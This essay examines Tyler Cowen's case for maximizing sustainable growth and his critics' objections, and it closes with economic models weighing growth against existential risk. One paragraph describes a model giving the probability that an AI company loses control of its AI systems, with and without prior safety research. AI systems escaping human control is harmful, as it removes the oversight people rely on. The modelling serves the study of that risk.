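Hanson agrees that we should care more about future people, and he asks whether Cowen would accept the measures this might require. His list includes abolishing taxes on bequests, making workers easier to fire, electing legislators for twenty years and letting people sell themselves into slavery. Cowen replied on Twitter that he had already endorsed much of the list, though not presidents for life, and that he wanted readers to stop "obsessing over particular policies". He did not address the point about consistency.

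### Why make richer grandchildren richer still?

Joshua Kim, a sociologist at Dartmouth, accepts that growth matters but asks why it should override everything else. Even if growth stays below 2 percent a year, he expects American income per person to rise from about $60,000 to about $90,000 by 2050. He would give up some growth for better community colleges and a $15 minimum wage, and he wants to know why making his grandchildren even richer should come first.

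Kim's question is a serious one under the Ramsey formula. If η is 1, welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar adds a third as much welfare for someone three times as rich. Taking a dollar from Kim's contemporaries is then worthwhile only if it gives those grandchildren more than three dollars.

Faster growth can pass this test, because tripling anyone's income adds the same amount of welfare however rich they were before. But the welfare gain grows only linearly over time, while the income gain grows exponentially. With η = 2, if an economy grows at 4 percent a year instead of 2, the yearly gain in welfare peaks after about 35 years and then shrinks toward zero, because people would have been rich by then anyway.

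Zero discounting and compounding do not by themselves imply that growth should be as fast as possible. Cowen acknowledges in his 2007 article that under standard theory the best growth rate is below the maximum, because at the maximum people could always gain by consuming a little more now. He prefers an overtaking test, under which one growth path is better than another if it rises above the other and stays there for, say, fifty or two hundred years.

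Taken literally, that test demands too much. In the simple model where output is a fixed proportion of capital, a country that saves more eventually overtakes one that saves less, even if the first saves 99 percent of its income and the second 95 percent. Cowen avoids this by treating growth maximization as a practical rule rather than a first principle of morality. He adds that extreme sacrifice would not maximize growth in practice, because people would stop working so hard, and that the duty to save is weaker when extra investment earns little.

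Cowen had already given his main answer to Kim's question in the opening essay. He concedes there that someone who cares only about happiness has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth beyond a comfortable level. But he is a pluralist, meaning he thinks truth, beauty and justice are valuable apart from the happiness they bring. A richer society produces more creative work and gives more people access to it. Its workplaces tend to be kinder, and its members have more chances to travel and discover things. Cowen thinks these values make the case for growth "strongly compelling".

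Pluralism does help Cowen, since an extra dollar's value to creativity or discovery may fall more slowly than its value to happiness. But he mostly compares rich societies with poor ones, while Kim is asking about rich societies becoming richer. A pluralist may also give independent weight to equality or to the security of people alive now.

Cowen replied to Kim that wise spending on education should also raise growth, so there is less conflict than Kim supposes. He would support redistribution that increases growth, such as programs against malnutrition, and oppose redistribution that slows it. In Cato Unbound's *Economic Growth?* (2019), Kim asked again for one concrete case in which his moderately liberal views would leave his grandchildren worse off. Cowen answered that worldwide income inequality had been falling for decades and that pro-growth policies would help the poor further, but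 he did not give such a case.

### Uncertainty and the status quo

Concern for the distant future is also hard to act on because we know so little about that future. When a driver stops at a traffic light, other people get home at slightly different times and conceive different children. One of those children, or a descendant, could be another Hitler. A consequentialist then seems unable to judge any act. Cowen replies that we should pursue benefits large enough to stand out above what he calls the "froth" of uncertainty. If the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, a large expected gain from growth remains. He also recommends investing in good institutions, which should help in many possible futures.

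Callard thinks this ignorance leads Cowen back to the status quo. She suggests that helping people in a thousand years is a much harder version of buying a present for a teenager you last met as a toddler. If we cannot know how to do the good we ought to do, the best course is to keep things roughly as they are. Cowen's advice to work hard, save and be loyal to family and friends would then be common sense with an unusual justification.

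Cowen answers that he is more radical than Callard realizes, because there is no reason to think current policy already maximizes sustainable growth. The other respondent, the entrepreneur Eli Dourado, lists policies he thinks growth requires, including denser building in productive cities, much more immigration and more basic research, so the rule need not be conservative. But Callard's criticism holds for the book alone, because the list depends on Dourado's views about what causes growth, which a reader could not derive from Cowen's philosophical argument.

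### The elderly and replaceable lives

Cowen's own example of a radical proposal is to spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young. He defends it in the book by suggesting that public policy should move closer to valuing lives at what it would cost to replace them. Nobody should pay $1 million to repair a house that could be rebuilt for $500,000. By the same reasoning, Callard explains, we should not spend $4 million to save one person when a new one would cost $10,000. Cowen himself doubts that replacement cost is the right measure of a life, but thinks policy should give it some weight.

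Callard replies that human beings, unlike houses, cannot replace one another, so a later child does not make up for any of the value of a child who has died. She adds that age is irrelevant even on Cowen's reasoning, which would favor giving two more years to a ninety-year-old over giving one more year to a twenty-year-old.

Cowen responds that lives are either comparable or not, and that if they are not, nobody can rank social outcomes or set a health budget. Callard answers with an example from teaching. She meets each student to discuss an outline but refuses to read drafts, because she has decided how much she owes each of them without comparing the value of their minds. A government could likewise ask how much medical care it owes each person.

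A health service that cannot meet all these obligations would still have to choose between patients. But choosing the treatment that adds more years does not imply that a newborn could replace either patient, so Callard's objection to replaceability stands. Cowen could instead argue that spending on the young does more for growth. Callard notes that Cowen has not established this empirical claim, and that people who expect care in old age may take more useful risks when they are young. In his last reply, Cowen said that official values of life serve partly to advertise society's respect for human dignity. Callard answered that this is false advertising if Cowen does not believe in that dignity when he allocates money.

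### The rights constraint

Cowen forbids some acts, such as torturing and killing innocent babies, even if they would raise long-run growth, but he gives no theory of why. He told Wiblin that his view of rights is "intuitionist", meaning that we simply see that certain acts are horrible, and he called rights "a kind of placeholder" in the book.

Cowen leaves much about these rights undefined. He told Carroll on episode 19 of the Mindscape podcast that some rights are absolute, while a 2019 review for the Cato Institute quotes the book as calling them "semi-absolute", which allows exceptions when upholding them would have very bad consequences. He does not say how bad the consequences must be. He also leaves open whether people have a right to be rescued. The review in *Comment* interprets him as putting positive rights, which are claims to help, into Wealth Plus and treating only negative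 rights, such as freedom from torture, as constraints. On that reading, a right to medical care could be given up for faster growth, since Wealth Plus allows one good to be traded for another.

It matters which rights Cowen includes. In 2007 he observed that a talented entrepreneur will probably earn a higher return on money than a disabled great-grandmother, so a concern for growth gives some reason to transfer resources from her to the entrepreneur. He suggested that a rights constraint might rule this out but did not name the right. It cannot simply be a right to keep one's property, because he sees no moral problem with modest taxes in a democracy.

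Cowen also argues that uncertainty supports rights. He considers killing a baby to gain $5 billion of GDP. Nobody can know whether the long-run results would be good, so we may refuse without fearing that we have made the future worse. This argument works when the benefit is small, and $5 billion was only about 0.025 percent of American GDP at the time. If the benefit were large enough to stand out despite the uncertainty, Cowen could rely only on intuition. The argument also weakens the case for modest growth policies, whose benefits may be just as small relative to the uncertainty. He responds by remaining agnostic about most small policies that affect only the present and near future.

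### Weak points that Cowen names

Cowen worries most that progress may reverse itself. If societies that get ahead tend to fall back to where they were, no policy brings lasting benefits and the rule gives no basis for choosing among policies. He told Wiblin that he cannot refute this view. He said that even if it had a 37 percent chance of being true, the other 63 percent would dominate an expected-value calculation. That is plausible when trying requires only modest sacrifices, but it assumes that faster growth does not itself make a collapse more likely. Dourado asked about that possibility in another question.

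The other weakness concerns animals, which the Foresight Institute lists first in its summary of a talk where Cowen discussed known problems with the argument. Growth has benefited people, but they have also taken over wild habitats and expanded factory farming. Cowen admits that the book gives little guidance on weighing these harms against human gains, and says other philosophers have not solved the problem either. Adding animal welfare to Wealth Plus would not solve it, because someone would still have to decide how much an animal's suffering counts against a person's income.

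## Extinction risk, the time horizon and the dispute with longtermists

In the Cato Unbound debate, Dourado presented Cowen with a bet that had an even chance of instantly tripling the world's wealth or destroying civilization. On average the bet would raise the world's wealth by 50 percent, but Dourado expected Cowen to refuse it and asked what in his theory justified refusing. The question is hard to avoid under zero discounting, because if everyone who might ever live counts equally, preventing extinction may do far more good than speeding up growth. Many supporters of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, therefore put extinction risk first.

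Dourado suggested two possible rules. A society could judge any gamble that might annihilate civilization by its worst outcome, and all other gambles by their expected value. Or it could build risk aversion into Wealth Plus, but then someone has to decide how much. He saw that judging every gamble by its worst outcome would make growth nearly impossible. His first rule applies that test to fewer gambles but has a similar problem, because almost any powerful new technology carries some small chance of catastrophe.

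Cowen replied that he does not believe in maximizing "the expected value of civilization" and places "special weight on the costs of extinction". He would refuse a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the galaxy and a 49 percent chance of losing it. Refusing this bet commits him to more than refusing Dourado's would. Someone who maximized expected welfare might well refuse Dourado's bet, because tripling people's wealth usually does much less than triple their welfare. But Cowen refuses his own bet even if it doubles everything of value in the galaxy, which would make the expected gain 2 percent. Taking ten such bets in a row would raise the expected value by 22 percent but leave only about a 1 in 840 chance that anything survived.

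Counting the loss at 1.05 times its ordinary value is enough to reject the bet, so Cowen's refusal does not show how much special weight he has in mind. But any extra weight on extinction strengthens the case for putting safety ahead of growth. Cowen admitted that his book offers no solution when the two conflict. He thinks that better institutions promote both in most real cases, and that his arguments apply best to outcomes within the range of current growth trajectories.

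### The exchange with Wiblin

Wiblin, then research director of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked in the 2018 interview why Cowen wanted to raise the growth rate instead of making sure it never falls to zero. Cowen answered that "sustainable" covers both aims. Earlier drafts of the book contained much more on extinction risk. He began cutting this material when the judge Richard Posner published a book on the subject, but he had not changed his mind about any of it. He endorsed most of what effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, had written on extinction risk, but thought people underestimated growth. In the Cato Unbound debate he criticized effective altruism, which he admires, for underestimating growth too.

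He also argued that growth and stability usually go together, because poor societies get conquered or cannot cope with a drought. If the United States stopped growing, he would expect many free countries to collapse or lose their freedom, and there would be less money for science that might stop an asteroid. Wiblin objected that this shows only that we need enough growth, and that going from 4 percent a year to 8 might not make anything more stable. Cowen replied that America was growing at 2.7 percent during a strong recovery, which was nowhere near too fast.

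That is a good argument for faster growth in America in 2018, but a rule of maximizing growth also has to hold when growth is 8 percent. The argument from conquest also depends on growing faster than one's rivals. Wiblin brought up the Soviet Union, whose rapid growth under Stalin helped it build nuclear weapons. Cowen called that growth "a huge plus" because it allowed the Soviets to stop the Nazis. Wiblin answered that in 1949 nobody could have known how stable the nuclear standoff would be.

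Cowen was himself fairly pessimistic about war, and put the chance of two countries exchanging nuclear weapons within thirty years at 5 percent or more. He thought human extinction within a century extremely unlikely, but gave at least a 10 percent chance that civilization would collapse within a thousand years into something like the violent bands of the *Mad Max* films. He expected the yearly risk of extinction to rise over the next century, mainly because destructive power would become cheaper and easier to carry.

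Wiblin said that, given those odds, he would nearly always advise someone to work on preventing a great-power war before working on growth. Businesses and workers already have strong incentives to make the economy grow, while few people work on preventing war. Cowen agreed that people should do such work and called nuclear weapons "always the number one issue". But he did not know what an ordinary person could do about them, whereas most people can do something for growth.

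This is a reasonable answer for someone choosing a career, but less so for a government, which can negotiate treaties and maintain its own arsenal. Cowen named some options in the same interview, including better warning systems and safer ways of guaranteeing retaliation. But he ruled out stopping technological progress. He said that even if we knew only a society of "hobbits" would survive, we would have to become brutal totalitarians to create one, and might bring on the nuclear war we were trying to avoid.

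### How long civilization has to last

In a 2020 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen explained why he does not simply put safety first. His argument depends on a time horizon that is neither too short nor too long. Extra growth has no time to compound if civilization will end soon, but if civilization could last for an enormous time, "you just care about safety", because no gain from growth could justify risking so much. He recalled estimating, half joking, that we had another 700 or 800 years. He thought the likely cause of the end was war with weapons of mass destruction, since even a small yearly chance adds up. He meant the end of civilization as we know it, not necessarily the death of every human being.

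A constant yearly risk of this kind works like a discount rate. The following figures are illustrative and not Cowen's. If civilization has the same chance p of ending each year, it will last about 1/p years on average, so an expected 750 years implies a risk of about 0.13 percent a year. The possible welfare of people a hundred years from now then counts for 88 percent of its full value, and that of people five hundred years from now for 51 percent. The rate is close to the 0.1 percent that Stern used to allow for extinction. It discounts later welfare only because that welfare is less likely to exist, a reason for discounting that Cowen and Parfit accepted in 1992 and that differs from pure time preference.

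The same arithmetic shows that Cowen's estimates do not fit together well. At a risk of 0.13 percent a year, the chance that civilization will end within a thousand years is about 74 percent. His 2018 figure for that chance was "at least" 10 percent. If it was exactly 10 percent, the constant yearly risk would be about 0.01 percent, and civilization would last about 9,500 years on average.

The value of safety also depends on how long it lasts. Eliminating the risk for this year alone adds only one expected year, or 0.13 percent of 750 years, because the risk returns to its old level next year. Permanently cutting the yearly risk by a tenth would add 83 years. Wiblin made part of this point when he noted that surviving this year is worth less if we are likely to destroy ourselves later.

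### The million-year possibility

Cowen's estimate of the horizon is only a guess, and a longtermist can ask what happens if he is wrong. The blog Applied Divinity Studies raised this question in a 34-page review of *Stubborn Attachments*, which Cowen excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Moral Foundations of Progress* and called "excellent and thought-provoking". The review assigns equal probability to humanity dying out within 100 years, within 1,000, or only after 1,000,000 or more. If humanity lasts exactly 100, 1,000 or 1,000,000 years in these cases, the longest accounts for 99.9 percent of the expected years. If the longest case has a probability of only 1 percent and the 1,000-year case has the other 99 percent, the longest still accounts for 91 percent.

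So Cowen needs to be almost certain that civilization won't last a million years, not just to think it will probably last less than a thousand. For the average to be 750 years, the chance of a million-year future can be at most 0.075 percent, even if every other possibility is immediate extinction. He may have been guessing the most likely length rather than the average, in which case his estimate doesn't answer the objection.

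He resists partly by distrusting wagers like Pascal's, in which a tiny chance of an immense reward outweighs everything else. On the podcast he raised this objection to "space optimists", who expect our successors to settle other galaxies. He said they can escape the obsession with safety only by becoming obsessed with space, so that the world we live in hardly matters. He conceded that if such an argument is right, it's right, but his intuition was that we need an ethics "that works for humans on earth". He also thinks the speed of light and the difficulty of travel will keep us here.

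But Cowen relied on expected value when it favored him, in his reply to the fear that progress always reverses itself. If a 63 percent chance of lasting progress was enough to decide that question, a one-third chance of a million-year future should be enough to decide this one. Even a 1 percent chance is not Pascalian, since people insure their houses against less likely fires. Cowen could consistently ignore chances below some threshold, or use expected value only within the range of outcomes he mentioned to Dourado. But he has not said where he would set the limit or why, so his rejection of Pascal's wager does not answer the review.

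His other answer is to improve institutions. The review's author paraphrases a private reply in which Cowen said that the far future does matter in expected-value calculations, but that this still favors practical work on institutions over philosophical argument. That is good advice when one reform serves both aims, as building a competent civil service probably does. But zoning reform does little to prevent nuclear war, and a government with a limited budget must still choose between the two aims.

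### Weighing growth against survival

The value of growth relative to survival depends on whether welfare keeps rising. Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste", which the review cites, treats growth as a way of reaching a very good final state sooner. In a second illustration, also not Cowen's, welfare soon levels off and the future lasts T years. Reaching that level a year earlier is then worth at most about 1/T of total welfare, which is 0.13 percent if the future lasts 750 years and one millionth if it lasts a million. In the million-year case, preventing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth as much as reaching that level a year sooner.

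The result is quite different if welfare never levels off. Suppose welfare starts near zero and rises in proportion to the logarithm of income. With growth at rate g, welfare in year t is gt, and total welfare over T years is gT²/2. A lasting increase in growth from 2 to 2.1 percent therefore adds 5 percent to the total, however long the future is. A very long horizon does not make growth trivial in this case, contrary to what both Cowen and his critics suppose.

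Survival is still important, because extra years come at the end, when people are best off. If civilization faces a constant yearly risk p, expected welfare in this model is g/p². The extra 0.1 points of growth are then worth as much as a permanent cut in the yearly risk from 0.133 percent to 0.130. Neither change is easy to bring about. Sumner doubts that governments can raise the long-run growth rate, and few safety measures lower the risk permanently.

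Endless growth is also hard to believe in. At 2 percent a year, income would be about 2.8 million times today's level after 750 years. After 10,000 years it would be about 10⁸⁶ times today's level, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cowen told Wiblin that technology might make life twice as good and quite a bit longer, but not a hundred times better, and that the world's population will probably stabilize and then decline a little. If so, total welfare will level off fairly soon. He added that we could go on increasing the number of happy people once we learn how to make people happier by changing the brain directly, but that he expects the world to end before we finish.

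On Cowen's own forecast, growth is most valuable over the next few centuries, and its advantage over safety shrinks if civilization lasts much longer than that. The forecast gives him a reason to assume a middle horizon, but his conclusion depends heavily on that assumption.

### When faster growth lowers the risk

All these comparisons treat growth and survival as separate goods. If faster growth also makes extinction less likely, there may be no trade-off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. By existential risk they mean extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Cowen commented on an earlier version. When he posted the new abstract on Marginal Revolution,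 he added only "Self-recommending".

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version sets out the basic mechanism for risk from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose humanity is in a dangerous stage that carries a risk of 0.2 percent a year, lasts a century at the present pace and ends in safety. The yearly risks add up to 0.2, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.2), or 82 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the chance of survival rises to 90 percent. If progress stops, the danger never ends and catastrophe is eventually certain. In a world that will never become safe enough, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary burst of growth.

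This gives no reason to believe that a safe stage is coming. The economists argue that one can be expected because richer people will pay more for safety, since an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In their model, technology level A makes consumption A possible, but a government can reduce consumption to Ax, with x between 0 and 1, to lower the risk. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α x^β, where β is greater than α. If α = 1 and β = 2, and the government halves x when technology doubles, consumption stays the same and the risk falls by half. A government that cares enough about survival can therefore let the risk rise at first and later bring it down toward zero, even though each new technology is dangerous in itself.

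Faster growth can still lead to catastrophe if safety measures don't keep up. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule that growth cannot speed up. Humanity may survive if dangerous technology advances slowly enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite number, but above a certain rate the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain. So the favorable result applies when everything that affects the risk speeds up, including safety measures, which requires much more than raising GDP.

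Developing technology may also be dangerous in itself. If each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, pulling faster doesn't change the total risk, though stopping would reduce it. But running many experiments at once may be more dangerous than running them one after another. The December 2025 version, in a passage reproduced by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), concludes that in that case faster growth raises the risk from developing technology, but the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

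In a simple model, v is the speed of progress, a is the yearly risk from existing technology, and bv² is the yearly risk from experiments. Each unit of progress takes 1/v years, so its total risk is a/v + bv. Going faster reduces the first term and increases the second, and the total is lowest when v = √(a/b). The model shows that standing still is not safe, but it doesn't show that present growth is too slow, because nobody has measured a or b for the world as a whole.

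Other models are less favorable to Cowen. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a future in which artificial intelligence speeds up growth but the risk of extinction rises with consumption. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly, with η above 1 in the Ramsey formula, their planner accepts very little extinction risk however fast the growth. More wealth soon adds little to welfare, much as in the case where welfare levels off. A positive rate of pure time preference has opposing effects in this model, because it reduces the weight of future benefits as well as future dangers.

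Slowing down can also be safer if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that can do safety research first and then develop its systems at the normal pace. In a scenario based on forecasters' judgments, the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent at full speed. Doing the research first lowers it to 8 percent, even if the research is barely productive enough to meet the regulator's limits on danger and delay. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service because of the delay. A delay without safety research would only prolong the danger from existing systems.

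War is the hardest case for the argument that wealth brings safety. In a discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to buy dangerous weapons however rich they are. A country may prefer safety to extra consumption and still build a weapon because it expects its rival to do so. The objection is especially awkward for Cowen because he expects war to end civilization, and his main example of growth bringing stability is a country rich enough to defend itself. Growth protects that country by putting it ahead of its rivals, but if all of the countries grow equally fast, each will face better-armed enemies.
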